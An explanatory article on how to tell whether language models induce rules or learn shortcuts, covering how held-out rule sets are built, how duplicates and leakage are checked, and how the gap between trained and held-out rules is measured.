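# Telling rule induction from shortcut learning in language models with held-out rules

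## What separates a learned rule from a shortcut?

Rule induction means using examples to work out a general rule that also gives correct answers on new cases. Researchers test language models for it with puzzles in which the model reads some labelled examples, then states the rule behind the labels or applies it to a new case. A high score on these puzzles is weaker evidence of rule induction than it seems, because several ways of answering usually fit the same examples, and some of them use the wrong rule or no rule at all.

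A shortcut can fit the same examples as the intended rule and still fail on a new one. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a puzzle about trains, and a variant with four trains shows the problem. Trains 1 and 2 each pull one short red car and go east. Train 3 pulls a long blue car, train 4 pulls a long green one, and both go west. The intended rule is "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". But "trains 1 and 2 are eastbound" also gets all four right, and so does "a train is eastbound if its car is short". If a fifth train pulls a long red car, the red-car rule classifies it as eastbound and the short-car rule classifies it as westbound. The answer that only lists trains 1 and 2 gives no basis for classifying it.

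The list and the short-car rule are both shortcuts. A shortcut is a simpler way of answering that agrees with the intended rule on the training cases but fails when the two give different answers.

The four trains give no reason to prefer colour to length, so it would be unfair to blame a solver for choosing the short-car rule. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) therefore require the examples in each task of *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a set of rule-induction text adventure games, to be sufficient to recover the target rule. In one task, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it, and its role determines the weapon's colour. If two examples differ in both class and role, a solver can't tell which trait determines size and which determines colour, so the task includes pairs in which only one trait changes. In the train puzzle, adding train 5 to the examples with the label "eastbound"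 would likewise eliminate the short-car rule, but not the list, since an entry can be added for each new example.

### A shortcut as a shorter description

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the idea a precise form. Let X be the set of training inputs and f the intended rule. Fix some language for describing predictors, and let L(f) be the number of bits it takes to describe f. A shortcut is then a predictor r for which

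r(x) = f(x) for every x in X, and L(r) < L(f).

r and f give the same outputs on all the training inputs. They must differ on some other input, because they have different lengths, and length is a property of the function itself, however it is written.

One worked example uses strings of zeros and ones. The intended rule accepts a string if it consists of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training set contains all 31 strings of up to four symbols, including the empty string, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. A predictor that accepts only those two strings is right on the whole training set. With a training set this small, the two-item list can also be shorter to write down than the general rule, which has to check for a block of zeros, then a block of ones, then equal lengths.

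The list makes its first mistake at 000111. Five-symbol strings cannot distinguish the two predictors, since a string of odd length cannot split into equal halves and both predictors reject all 32 of them. Even at six symbols, the list gets 63 of 64 strings right, so a tester who drew six-symbol strings at random would measure about 98% accuracy for a predictor that had learned no rule. Harder or longer test cases help only if they include inputs on which the candidate predictors disagree.

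Shortcuts of this formal kind need not be lists. In another example from the same paper, the intended rule is that two marked points must sit exactly opposite each other on one ring. In every negative training case, the points lie on separate rings, so a predictor that only checks whether any path joins them will be right on all the training data.

### Why similar test cases cannot tell them apart

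The usual check in machine learning is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and test on the part set aside. This catches crude memorising, since a rule that only lists trains 1 and 2 fails on the next eastbound train, but it misses a rule that relies on a regularity present in all the data. If the process that makes the trains paints only short cars red, every new red car will be short, and the two rules will both score 100% however many trains the tester draws.

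*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected failures of this sort from across the field and popularised the term "shortcut learning". In its toy example, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when shape and position were no longer linked, because it had learned the positions. The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

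Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" only for decision rules that work on test data similar to the training data but fail on systematically different data. They call a rule that fails even on similar data ordinary overfitting. Yang and colleagues define shortcuts more broadly to include both, which suits puzzles where a grader checks only the examples shown, so an answer that just lists them can pass. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the problem beyond toy tasks, in medical imaging, language processing and genomics, where predictors that scored equally well on data from the training domain behaved very differently once deployed.

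Learning theory offers no protection here, and Yang and colleagues explain why. Suppose a predictor with a description of L bits fits all n training examples. A standard result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on further cases from the same source is at most

(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With a description of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and δ at 0.01, the bound is about 0.7%. The shortcut has a shorter description than the intended rule, which lowers its bound and gives it a better guarantee. But the guarantee covers only test cases from the same source as the training data (independent and identically distributed, or IID), so any difference between the two predictors on other cases is "invisible to the IID bound".

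A learner that always picks the shortest predictor consistent with its data will pick the shortcut whenever one exists. Neural networks are not exactly such learners, but they do lean towards simple functions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model the leaning as a trade-off between two costs. For a predictor p and N training examples, the total is

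L(p) + N × D(p),

where D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that p's errors and misplaced confidence cost. With few examples the first term dominates and a crude predictor wins. As N grows, its mistakes add up until a longer and more accurate predictor becomes the cheaper choice. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits in which colour gave an easy but unreliable clue to the answer. The networks moved from colour to shape at roughly the amount of data the formula predicted, and they moved sooner when the colour clue was noisier. Over all their set-ups, including some where the rival to shape was a set of complicated watermarks, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

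More data will sometimes drive out a shortcut, but under the formula this happens only if the shortcut makes mistakes on the training data. If D is zero for the shortcut, more data from the same source will not remove it. The preference for simplicity is not always harmful. In the watermark experiments, the watermarks predicted the answer better than the digit's shape did but took far more data to learn, so this preference kept the networks relying on shape for a while.

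However, "simpler" can mean shorter to state or easier to learn. A list of ten eastbound trains is longer than the red-car rule, but a model that writes out the list avoids searching for a rule. Marty and colleagues estimate a predictor's length by how few examples a network needs to learn it, which is closer to what matters in practice. By that measure, the short-car rule is simpler than the red-car rule for a learner that picks up car length more readily than colour, even though both rules take the same number of words.

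### Rules and exemplars

The older question of whether a learner uses rules at all comes from cognitive psychology. A rule-based learner classifies a new case by the fewest features that separate two categories, while an exemplar-based learner compares the case with remembered examples on all their features at once.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, turned the distinction into a test for machine learning. Suppose a green diamond is a "dax", a purple circle is a "fep", and the learner has to name a green circle. Its colour suggests dax and its shape suggests fep, so the answer shows only which feature the learner picks up more easily. Now add a purple diamond, also a fep. A rule-based learner infers that shape does not matter, since feps come in both shapes, and calls the green circle a dax. An exemplar-based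 learner stays undecided, because the purple diamond shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle. To measure how exemplar-based a learner is, the researchers took the accuracy of learners that had seen only the two diamonds and subtracted the accuracy of learners that had also seen the purple circle. A purely rule-based learner shows no difference. Standard neural networks tended to be exemplar-based.

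Whether a language model generalises by rule or by exemplar depends on where the information comes from. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) adapted the test to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Networks they trained from scratch generalised by rule from information stored in their weights during training, but by exemplar from information in the prompt. A pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based on examples in the prompt, while one with a billion was effectively exemplar-based. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that in a number-guessing task language models relied more on mathematical rules than people did, because people moved flexibly between rules and similarity.

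A learner can be rule-based and still have the wrong rule, though. The short-car answer and the star-and-moon network's reliance on position both count as rules in this sense.

### Within one problem and across training

A model can avoid rule induction at two levels, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

Within a single problem, a model may list the examples it was shown, or judge new cases by their resemblance to them, without finding the rule. *MIRAGE* (2024) reports that language models could label new cases correctly from fewer observations than they needed to state the rule, apparently by relying on the observed facts closest to the test case. Zheng and colleagues therefore score both how efficiently a model acts on a hidden rule and whether it can state the rule. People beat the strongest model they tested by 13% on the first measure and by 30% on the second. To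 test for shortcuts within a problem, one can apply the model's stated answer to new trains, including some on which the likely shortcuts disagree, or rename the trains and check whether the answer still works, as Helff and colleagues do.

Suppose a model has trained on thousands of puzzles about trains, all built from the same fifty rules. It can store those rules in its weights and use the examples in a new puzzle only to pick out which one applies. Its answer will be a correctly stated rule that labels new trains properly and still works after any renaming. Picking from a fixed list is a kind of inference, but it doesn't help the model when a puzzle uses a fifty-first rule. The test for this level is therefore a puzzle whose rule was absent from training. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes keeping 20 of 112 rules out of a model's training for this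 reason.

In *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) described a more extreme version in systems that train on many small tasks to learn new ones quickly. In one example, a network must predict how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position, which a few sample pictures show. If training involves only a few objects, the network can memorise the standard position of each and ignore the samples. It will then work on new pictures of those objects but not on a new object. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) calls this memorization overfitting. One remedy is to shuffle the labels from task to task so that the input alone never determines the answer. Train puzzles already have this protection if the same train can go east in one puzzle and west in the next. The model then has to use the examples, though it can still use them only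 to choose among stored rules.

Yin and colleagues also point out that storing every task takes more information than learning how to adapt to each. That favours induction when there are many training rules. When there are few, storing them may be the simpler solution, as the two-item list was for strings of up to four symbols.

Much of the training at issue today is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In RLVR, a program checks each answer, and the model receives a reward only if the answer passes.

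Evaluators look for stored rules by comparing two scores. The training-rule score, T, is the model's score on new problems made from the training rules, which are the rules behind its training problems. The held-out score, H, is its score on problems made from held-out rules, which evaluators keep out of that training and use only for testing. The gap, G, is T minus H in percentage points, so a model that scores 90% on the training rules and 60% on the held-out rules has a gap of 30 points. Elsewhere in machine learning, "held-out data" often means new examples of a familiar kind, like the problems used to calculate T.

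*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports real scores of this form, but for held-out names rather than held-out rules. The researchers mixed sequences that followed a single rule into a language model's training data, then tested the model on 300 prompts with names from those sequences and 300 with names that did not appear in them. At a mixing rate of 0.30, the model scored 100% on the familiar names and 75.7% on the new ones, a gap of 24.3 points. At a rate of 0.05, it scored 100% and 90.3%, a gap of 9.7 points. The model trained without any such sequences scored 21.7% and 28.3%, so it had the smallest gap of the three, minus 6.6 points, even though it had not learned the rule.

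## How is a set of held-out rules built?

An evaluator can keep five kinds of material out of training. From the weakest test to the strongest, they are new problems under a training rule, new names or objects, new compositions of known primitives, new primitives, and a new kind of task. A primitive is a basic rule, such as "blue objects qualify". A composition combines primitives, such as "blue objects and circles qualify". The first two tests still use a training rule, so they do not measure performance on held-out rules.

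### New problems and new names

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* includes tests at several of these levels. Its puzzles come from an earlier experiment in which people saw sets of one to five shapes and had to work out which ones counted as "wudsy". The shapes varied in colour, form and size. Of the 112 hidden rules, 34 combine these features using "and", "or", "not" and "one or the other but not both". The other 78 also depend on the other shapes in the set, as in "the only blue object".

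In one experiment, the researchers tuned Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, on lists of shapes for all 112 rules, then tested it on new lists for the same rules. To measure how well the model predicted people's answers, including their mistakes, they compared the share of people who called each shape wudsy with the probability the model gave to "True". The tuned model had an R², the square of the correlation between the two, of 0.848. A version tuned on the correct labels was 92.7% accurate but had an R² of only 0.576, so high accuracy did not guarantee a close fit to people's answers.

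Testing on fresh lists rules out memorised answers to particular lists. But as the researchers note, the model may still have learned a separate heuristic for each rule, since it saw every rule in tuning. Tests at this level measure T, the training-rule score.

Testing a rule on new names is slightly more demanding. In *Copying Before Suppression*, the rule applies to sentences that mention two people, one of them twice, such as "Ana and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave a ball to". The correct continuation is Ana, the name that appears once. The researchers built 4,000 training sequences from eight sentence frames, then used the same frames in the test with different names. Besides the mixing rates of 0.05 and 0.30 described above, they tried 0.15. At this rate the model scored 91.0% on unseen names, close to its result at 0.05 and well above its result at 0.30, the rate that gave it the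 most practice. The scores on the training names did not reveal this difference, because they were 100% at all three rates.

A high score on unseen names shows that the model has not tied the rule to particular names, but not that the model would find a different rule, because the test contains only one rule.

Some tests that seem to use new rules mostly put new words into familiar ones. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, examined 200 held-out grammars from a benchmark that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2023. Each grammar gives meanings to invented words and has three function rules, such as one in which a certain word swaps the phrases on either side of it. A network reads 14 examples, then translates new phrases. Every grammar was new as a whole, but 178 of the 200 used a combination of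 rule forms that had already occurred in training, with different words. Another 21 combined familiar forms in new ways, and one contained a new form.

A small transformer trained for the task scored 95.2% on this set. When Willkomm and colleagues tested it on a very simple form that was absent from its training, in which a function returns only one of its arguments, it scored 0%. The 95.2% is good evidence that the transformer can handle new words, but little evidence that it can handle new rules.

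### New compositions

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a formal definition of a composition test. Let C be the set of combinations, P the primitives and R the ways of combining them. The test must satisfy

C_test ∩ C_train = ∅, P_test ⊆ P_train and R_test ⊆ R_train.

The training data must include every primitive in the test set and every way of combining them, but none of the test combinations themselves. For example, "jump and turn left" can be a test command if training covers "jump", "turn left" and the use of "and" with other commands.

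The wudsy study included a test close to this level. The researchers tuned a second copy of Gemma on 92 of the 112 rules and tested both copies on the other 20, which were randomly chosen. The two copies' R² values did not differ significantly, and the copy tuned on 92 rules predicted people's answers much better than the untuned model did, so tuning helped with rules it did not include. However, a comparison over 20 rules could miss a modest difference, and the test again measured fit to human responses, so the result does not show that the two copies were equally accurate. The researchers also note that the 20 rules share components with the 92.

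How much shared components help depends on whether they appeared together in training. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, tested this with Sudoku-like puzzles on a six-by-six grid. Every puzzle requires each row and column to contain all six numbers once, and adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One kind of added rule links two rows. For example, each number in row 6 might have to be 3 more than the number above it in row 1, wrapping from 6 back to 1. The solver was a recurrent network with about a million parameters, not a language model. It saw two solved grids, then had to complete a third that followed the same rules. A control network of the same design received no information about the rules beyond the puzzle itself.

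| What is new in the test | Shown two solved grids | No rule information |
|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 95.2% | 60.5% |
| The full combination of rules | 95.4% | 65.4% |
| A pairing of rules that never occurred together in training | 82.3% | 63.1% |
| A rule whose components all occurred together in pairs | 90.8% | 56.7% |
| A rule with a pair of components that never occurred together | 65.0% | 52.1% |

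The last two rows use the same held-out rules and test puzzles. Only the training set differs, and changing it raises the score of the network shown solved grids from 65.0% to 90.8%. Both training sets include each component separately, so an evaluator who reported only that "all primitives occurred in training" would not distinguish between these two very different tests.

Gangloff and Hůla also gave the network a symbolic description of the rules in place of the solved grids. It scored 34.6% on the hardest test, 17.5 points below the control, although with familiar rules it had done slightly better with descriptions than with examples. A test that states the rule therefore cannot replace one in which the model must infer it.

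### New primitives and new kinds of task

Whether a rule counts as a new primitive depends on how finely the builder divides rules into parts. The link between rows 1 and 6 is a new primitive if each link is treated as a single unit, but a new composition if its parts are "link", "row", "1 and 6" and "plus 3". A rule is most clearly a new primitive when it involves a concept that no training rule uses.

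The wudsy study has one such case. None of its 112 rules refers to a majority or a minority, so the researchers added one rule for having the majority colour and one for having the minority colour. The model tuned on the original rules behaved almost exactly like the untuned model on both, which suggests that the benefit of tuning had depended on shared components. Adding the minority-colour rule to the tuning raised R² on the majority-colour rule from 0 to only 0.22. But this is a single pair of rules, with one list of shapes for each, and the researchers could not tell whether the two concepts were only weakly connected in the model or whether it needed more rules of that sort.

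Success with a new primitive would be stronger evidence of rule induction than success with a new composition, since the model could not assemble the answer from parts it had practised on the training rules. It still wouldn't show that this training taught the model to induce rules, because the model might already have known the primitive.

A held-out set can also use a new kind of task, so that the model has not practised even the puzzle format. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* gave the wudsy puzzles to language models without any tuning in its first experiment, and the researchers thought these puzzles were unlikely to resemble the models' ordinary training text. Over the last quarter of each list, Gemma 7B labelled 84.0% of shapes correctly, compared with 83.5% for people. This shows that Gemma 7B did not need training on this puzzle to label shapes well.

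Accurate labelling does not show that a model found the rule. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule as well as label the shapes. By the end of each list, it had stated a rule equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the 34 simpler rules. It never did so for the 78 rules under which a shape's label depends on the rest of its set, though it labelled 68.7% of shapes correctly in the last quarter. Instead, it mostly combined features of shapes that had qualified earlier. A new task also makes the performance gap harder to interpret, because everything about the problems changes at once, including their format and difficulty.

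### The same rule under another description

One of the held-out rules in the wudsy study is equivalent to a rule used in tuning. The held-out rule is "circle xor (not blue)", where "xor" means one or the other but not both. The study suggests that tuning on "circle xor blue" and "not (circle xor blue)" may have helped with it because the rules share components. But "not (circle xor blue)" is the same rule as the held-out one. Both accept blue circles and anything that is neither blue nor a circle, and reject everything else. The tuning data consisted of labelled shapes with no rule written out, so nothing in the data could distinguish the two. One duplicate would not explain the result for all 20 rules, but choosing rules at random from a list of differently worded ones does not prevent such duplicates.

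Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, found duplication on a much larger scale. In his experiment, one network sees worked examples of a change to a coloured grid and sends eight symbols to a second network, which has to make the same change to a new grid. He held out 212 two-step and 300 three-step transformations. But two steps can combine into a familiar transformation, as two quarter turns make a half turn. Training also included rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of every problem, so each training rule appeared in many forms. After checking each held-out transformation against all the training ones, Capone counted only 6 of the two-step transformations as new, against 100 of the three-step ones. He therefore tested generalisation on the three-step ones, since a score on the full two-step set would have measured almost only performance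 on training rules.

The remedy is to compare rules by the labels they give instead of by how they are written. This is easy for wudsy rules that concern a single shape, because three colours, three forms and three sizes make only 27 possible shapes, and two rules are the same if they give the same label to all 27. When there are too many inputs to list, a builder can compare rules on a large sample, which can reveal differences but cannot prove that two rules are identical.

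Xu and Guan (2026), in *SILICA*, made such a comparison while building a benchmark of invented languages. They generated 2,644 logical formulas, which had 2,411 distinct behaviours. They then kept only formulas whose outcomes differed from one another in at least four of 16 test positions. This removes near-duplicates as well as exact ones, since an answer stored for one formula would usually be right for its near-duplicate.

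### Looking for unintended cues

Even when a held-out rule is new, something else in the problem can give away the answer. This happens easily, and Xu and Guan rejected their first two designs for SILICA because of it.

Each SILICA problem concerns a language with eight unknown two-way features, such as whether a word means "fox" or "owl", so there are 256 possible languages. A formula in the prompt rules out some of these, and a few observations rule out more. The model has to answer a question about the language if the answer is the same in all the remaining candidates, and abstain otherwise. In one problem, three dictionary entries leave 16 candidates. "Helu" means "fox" in all 16, so the model should answer a question about its meaning. Sentences begin with the subject in eight of the candidates and with the verb in the other eight, so the model should abstain if asked which comes first.

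In the first design, a simple predictor that ignored the content of the observations chose correctly between answering and abstaining 93.05% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model could have used the same shortcut and appeared to reason well. The second design removed that shortcut but introduced another, because the number of remaining candidates revealed the correct choice in every problem.

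The final design always leaves 16 candidates and asks two questions about each set of observations, one that the model should answer and one that it should not. The observations alone therefore cannot indicate whether the model should answer. Xu and Guan then trained simple classifiers on the words and characters of the prompts and tested them on kinds of formula absent from the training data. All scored exactly 50%. Xu and Guan acknowledge that such audits cover only the shortcuts someone thought to look for.

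Scoring needs the same care, because a model can do moderately well by behaving the same way every time. Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, scored 49.5% on SILICA's main measure by abstaining on nearly everything, and a program that always abstains scores 50%. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 67.1% when it could write out its reasoning and 40.8% when it could not.

### Held out of which training?

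Leakage occurs when material from the held-out rules, or closely similar material, reaches the model before the test. The duplicate wudsy rule is an example of leakage through the tuning data. For language models, pretraining is a much larger source of leakage and is harder to control.

Evaluators usually call a rule "held out" when it was absent from the stage of training they are studying, typically tuning or reinforcement learning. The model may still have seen the rule in pretraining. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) calls one form of this "combination leakage", in which a test combination is missing from the evaluator's training set but present in the pretraining text. The problem grows with the amount of pretraining text. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in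 Machine Translation* (2023) describes a method for controlling which combinations appear on each side of a split, but notes that it does not carry over directly to pretrained models unless the pretraining data can be changed.

This affects how to read the 92-of-112 result. Tuning adjusted about 2% of Gemma's parameters, and the researchers think it more likely made the model rely more on concepts it already had than taught it new ones. If so, leaving out 20 rules made little difference because the model had not learned the others from tuning either. Even the name experiment, which trained its model from scratch, excluded the test names only from the constructed sequences. That model was also trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, where common first names may well appear.

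One check is to replace the words in a test with invented ones. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) found that pretrained models' scores dropped sharply when test words were replaced by ones they had not met in pretraining, while the scores of models trained from scratch did not. *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024) replaced verbs such as "manage" with made-up ones, and its main results held. Having seen the test words in pretraining evidently matters in some tests and not in others. Even with invented words, a model that has read about "exactly one of the two" in pretraining can still recognise that rule.

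Keeping a test set private stops its exact problems from leaking into training data, but it doesn't keep common rules out of that data. Evaluators can still isolate the effect of a later training stage by also testing the model from just before that stage, since both versions share the same pretraining.

### Checklist for a held-out set

- **Overlap of primitives.** List the primitives that the held-out rules share with the training rules, and which of them occur together in training. Compare rules by their outputs to find duplicates.
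- **Matched difficulty.** Check that the held-out problems are not simply harder. When Gangloff and Hůla moved from new combinations to the hardest new rules with the training set unchanged, the network shown solved grids fell from 98.0% to 65.0%. The control fell from 75.4% to 52.1%, so part of the first drop may have little to do with using the examples.
- **Matched format.** Keep lengths, layouts and answer types the same. Willkomm and colleagues' transformer scored 64.5% on inputs of eight symbols, the longest in its training, but 16.3% on inputs of nine.
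- **Number of rules.** Count rules separately from problems. SILICA has 12,288 questions but only 192 formula templates, and Xu and Guan calculate their uncertainty from the templates.
- **Whether the examples identify the rule.** Run a solver that sees only what the model sees. Xu and Guan's solver got every question right from the prompt alone. Gangloff and Hůla always showed two solved grids, which they say may be too few for some sets of rules, and a model that fails on those may have had no way to identify the rule.

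## How is the gap between trained and held-out rules calculated?

The plain gap, G = T − H, is the number of points the model loses when the rules are new. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, lists the same subtraction as a metric called the "ID-OOD Performance Gap". ID stands for in-distribution (test data like the training data) and OOD for out-of-distribution.

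T and H are average accuracies, which can be calculated over all shapes or over rules. Suppose a model labels 90% of shapes correctly under a rule with 75 test shapes and 50% under a rule with 25. Its accuracy over all 100 shapes is 80%, but the average of its accuracies on the two rules is 70%. The wudsy lists each contain 25 sets of varying size, so some rules can have more shapes than others. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* calculates accuracy separately for each rule, and averaging those figures gives every rule equal weight. From here on, T and H are averages over rules because the question is about rules.

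### Choosing a scale

A five-point gap can be a small part of one model's gain over guessing and nearly half of another's. Scores from Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, show this. They tuned open language models on 128 examples of a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on other datasets for the same task. In the table, T is the score on MNLI, the dataset used for tuning, H is the score on another dataset, SNLI, and c is the score expected from guessing, 50% here. SNLI is a new dataset rather than a new rule, but the gap is calculated the same way.

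| Measure | Formula | OLMo2 13B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training score | T | 61.2% | 87.4% |
| Held-out score | H | 56.7% | 81.8% |
| Gap | T − H | 4.5 points | 5.6 points |
| Relative gap | (T − H) / T | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Gap after correction for guessing | (T − H) / (1 − c) | 9.0 points | 11.2 points |
| Relative gap after the correction | (T − H) / (T − c) | 40% | 15% |
| Log-odds gap | ln[T / (1 − T)] − ln[H / (1 − H)] | 0.19 | 0.43 |

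The larger model has the larger gap in points and in log-odds, while the smaller model has the larger relative gap. (The table is only an exercise in arithmetic. The larger model's SNLI score varied by ±24.8 points over three runs, far too much to settle which model generalises better.)

The relative gap, G/T, is the share of its training-rule score that a model loses on held-out rules. Its weakness is that it uses 0% as the baseline, even though guessing on a two-option task scores 50%. The smaller model scored only 11.2 points above guessing on the training rules, and it lost 4.5 of those points on the held-out rules.

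Correcting for guessing moves the floor. Each score S becomes

(S − c) / (1 − c),

which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect solver. The corrected gap answers the question of how much of the distance between guessing and perfection separates the two scores. If c is the same for both sets of rules, the correction just divides every gap by 1 − c, so on two-option problems all gaps double and their order stays the same. It does more when the sets differ in format. Take an invented model that scores 80% on training problems with two options and 70% on held-out problems with four. Both scores become 60% after correction, and a gap of 10 points disappears.

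The best score a solver can get while ignoring the examples is a safer value for c than one divided by the number of options. If only a quarter of the shapes in a test qualify, for instance, a model that always answers "no" scores 75%. For Gangloff and Hůla's hardest grid puzzles, c could be the control network's score of 52.1%.

The formula also assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses at random. A model that follows a shortcut may score below chance. One small model in Boglioni and colleagues' experiment scored 46.3% on a dataset called PAWS, which becomes −7.4% after correction. Rounding such scores up to zero would discard a possible sign of a shortcut, although the shortcut rate measures shortcut use directly.

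Points near 100% are harder to gain than points near 50%, and measuring the gap in log-odds accounts for this. If p is the probability of a right answer, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose one model scores 99% on trained rules and 95% on held-out rules, while another scores 54% and 50%. Both gaps are 4 points. The first model goes from one error in a hundred to five, so its odds fall from 99:1 to 19:1, a log-odds gap of about 1.65. The second goes from 46 errors to 50, a log-odds gap of about 0.16. Raising e to the power of the gap gives the factor by which the odds fall, which is about 5.2 for the first model and 1.2 for the second.

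Log-odds are infinite for scores of 0% or 100%, and the scores on the training names in the name experiment were 100%. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the count. A perfect score then has log-odds of 5.7 on 300 prompts but 8.0 on 3,000, so the result depends largely on the size of the test.

When two models are compared on the same tests, these measures can rank them differently only if their T differs. If T is the same, a lower H gives a larger gap on every measure. None is the correct measure in general, but readers can calculate whichever they need if a study reports T, H and c.

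### Subtracting the baseline

The model may have had a gap before the training under study. Scores on the same problems for the baseline model, the version from just before that training, give two changes:

ΔT = T after training − T before training

ΔH = H after training − H before training

ΔT is how much the model improved on the rules it was trained on, and ΔH is how much it improved on the held-out rules. The difference, ΔT − ΔH, is how much the gap grew.

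In the name experiment, the model trained without the special sequences can serve as the baseline. Relative to that baseline, ΔT was 78.3 points and ΔH was 47.4 points at a mixing rate of 0.30. The gap grew by 30.9 points even though the model became much better at new names, so someone looking only at the gap might have concluded that the training had failed to generalise.

The baseline has practised neither set of rules in the training under study, so if it does better on one set, the likely reasons are difficulty or earlier exposure. Subtracting the baseline gap removes this initial difference only if it would have stayed the same number of points after training, and often it would not. Suppose a hypothetical model's accuracy rises from 30% to 98% on the trained rules and from 20% to 90% on the held-out rules. The gap falls from 10 points to 8, but the log-odds gap rises from 0.54 to 1.70,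 so whether the gap narrowed depends on the scale. The later discussion of shrinking gaps covers cases in which H barely changes.

Ratios of improvements are riskier than differences. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tuned one base model on mathematics in several ways and tested it on other subjects. Its "transferability index" divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. A version trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 79.6%, while one trained to imitate short worked solutions had an index of 741.5%, which, at face value, suggests much better generalisation.

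The individual scores are evidence against that reading. The reinforcement-learning version improved on all four tests of other kinds of reasoning, while the imitating version got worse on two of them, falling from 29.7% to 23.5% in coding and from 37.6% to 35.0% on medical questions. The imitating version's index was high partly because it had gained little in mathematics, which made the denominator small. It also scored 69.3% on a planning test, up from the base model's 10.7%, and this relative gain of 548% outweighed the other three results. Reporting ΔT and ΔH in points would have made all this clear immediately.

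### Effective and relative robustness

A better model usually scores higher on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Some of any rise in H is therefore expected from the rise in T, and researchers in image classification devised a way to subtract it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on newer collections that differ from it. They used 78 ordinary models to estimate the usual score on a new collection for a given ImageNet score.

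Two hypothetical models illustrate the problem. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the new test, but its score drops 14 points between the tests, while the first model's drops only 5.

Effective robustness is the held-out score minus the score that T predicts. In the notation used here,

effective robustness = H − β(T),

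where β(T) is the held-out score of a typical model with that T. To find β, Taori and colleagues plotted their ordinary models on log-odds axes, where the points lay close to a straight line. For one of the new collections, the line accounted for practically all the variation between models. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write such a line as

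log-odds of β(T) = w × log-odds of T + b,

with w and b chosen to fit the models. If w is 1, typical models all have the same log-odds gap, and effective robustness shows which ones depart from it.

Suppose w is 1 and b is −0.7. A typical model with a T of 80% then scores 66.5% on the new test, and one with a T of 90% scores 81.7%. The first hypothetical model is 8.5 points above the line, and the second is 5.7 points below it.

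A model can sit well above the line and still be a poor choice, because a method that lowers both scores may lower T so far that the predicted H falls even further. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, which is the change in the held-out score itself:

relative robustness = H with the new method − H without it.

Relative robustness, measured against the baseline model, is ΔH. It can disagree with effective robustness. Models trained to resist deliberate tampering with images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test with video frames, but the relative robustness of those built on one standard network averaged −8.5 points. These models had lost accuracy on the standard test, which lowered their predicted accuracy on the video frames, and they beat that lower prediction. A useful method should score above zero on both measures, and few of the 204 models did.

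The line makes sense only if T is measured on data like each model's own training data. Shi and colleagues compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with classifiers trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models appeared more robust when T was measured on ImageNet, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust when T was measured on YFCC. In each case, T was artificially low for the models trained on the other dataset, so the line predicted scores for them that were too low.

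Their correction tests every model on both kinds of familiar data, with scores T₁ and T₂, and predicts H from the two together:

log-odds of β(T₁, T₂) = w₁ × log-odds of T₁ + w₂ × log-odds of T₂ + b.

For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. The same error can occur when comparing two language models trained on different rules. If one trained on rules 1 to 50 and the other on rules 51 to 100, using the first fifty to calculate T for both would make the second model look better than it is. Correcting this requires knowing what each model trained on, which companies often keep secret.

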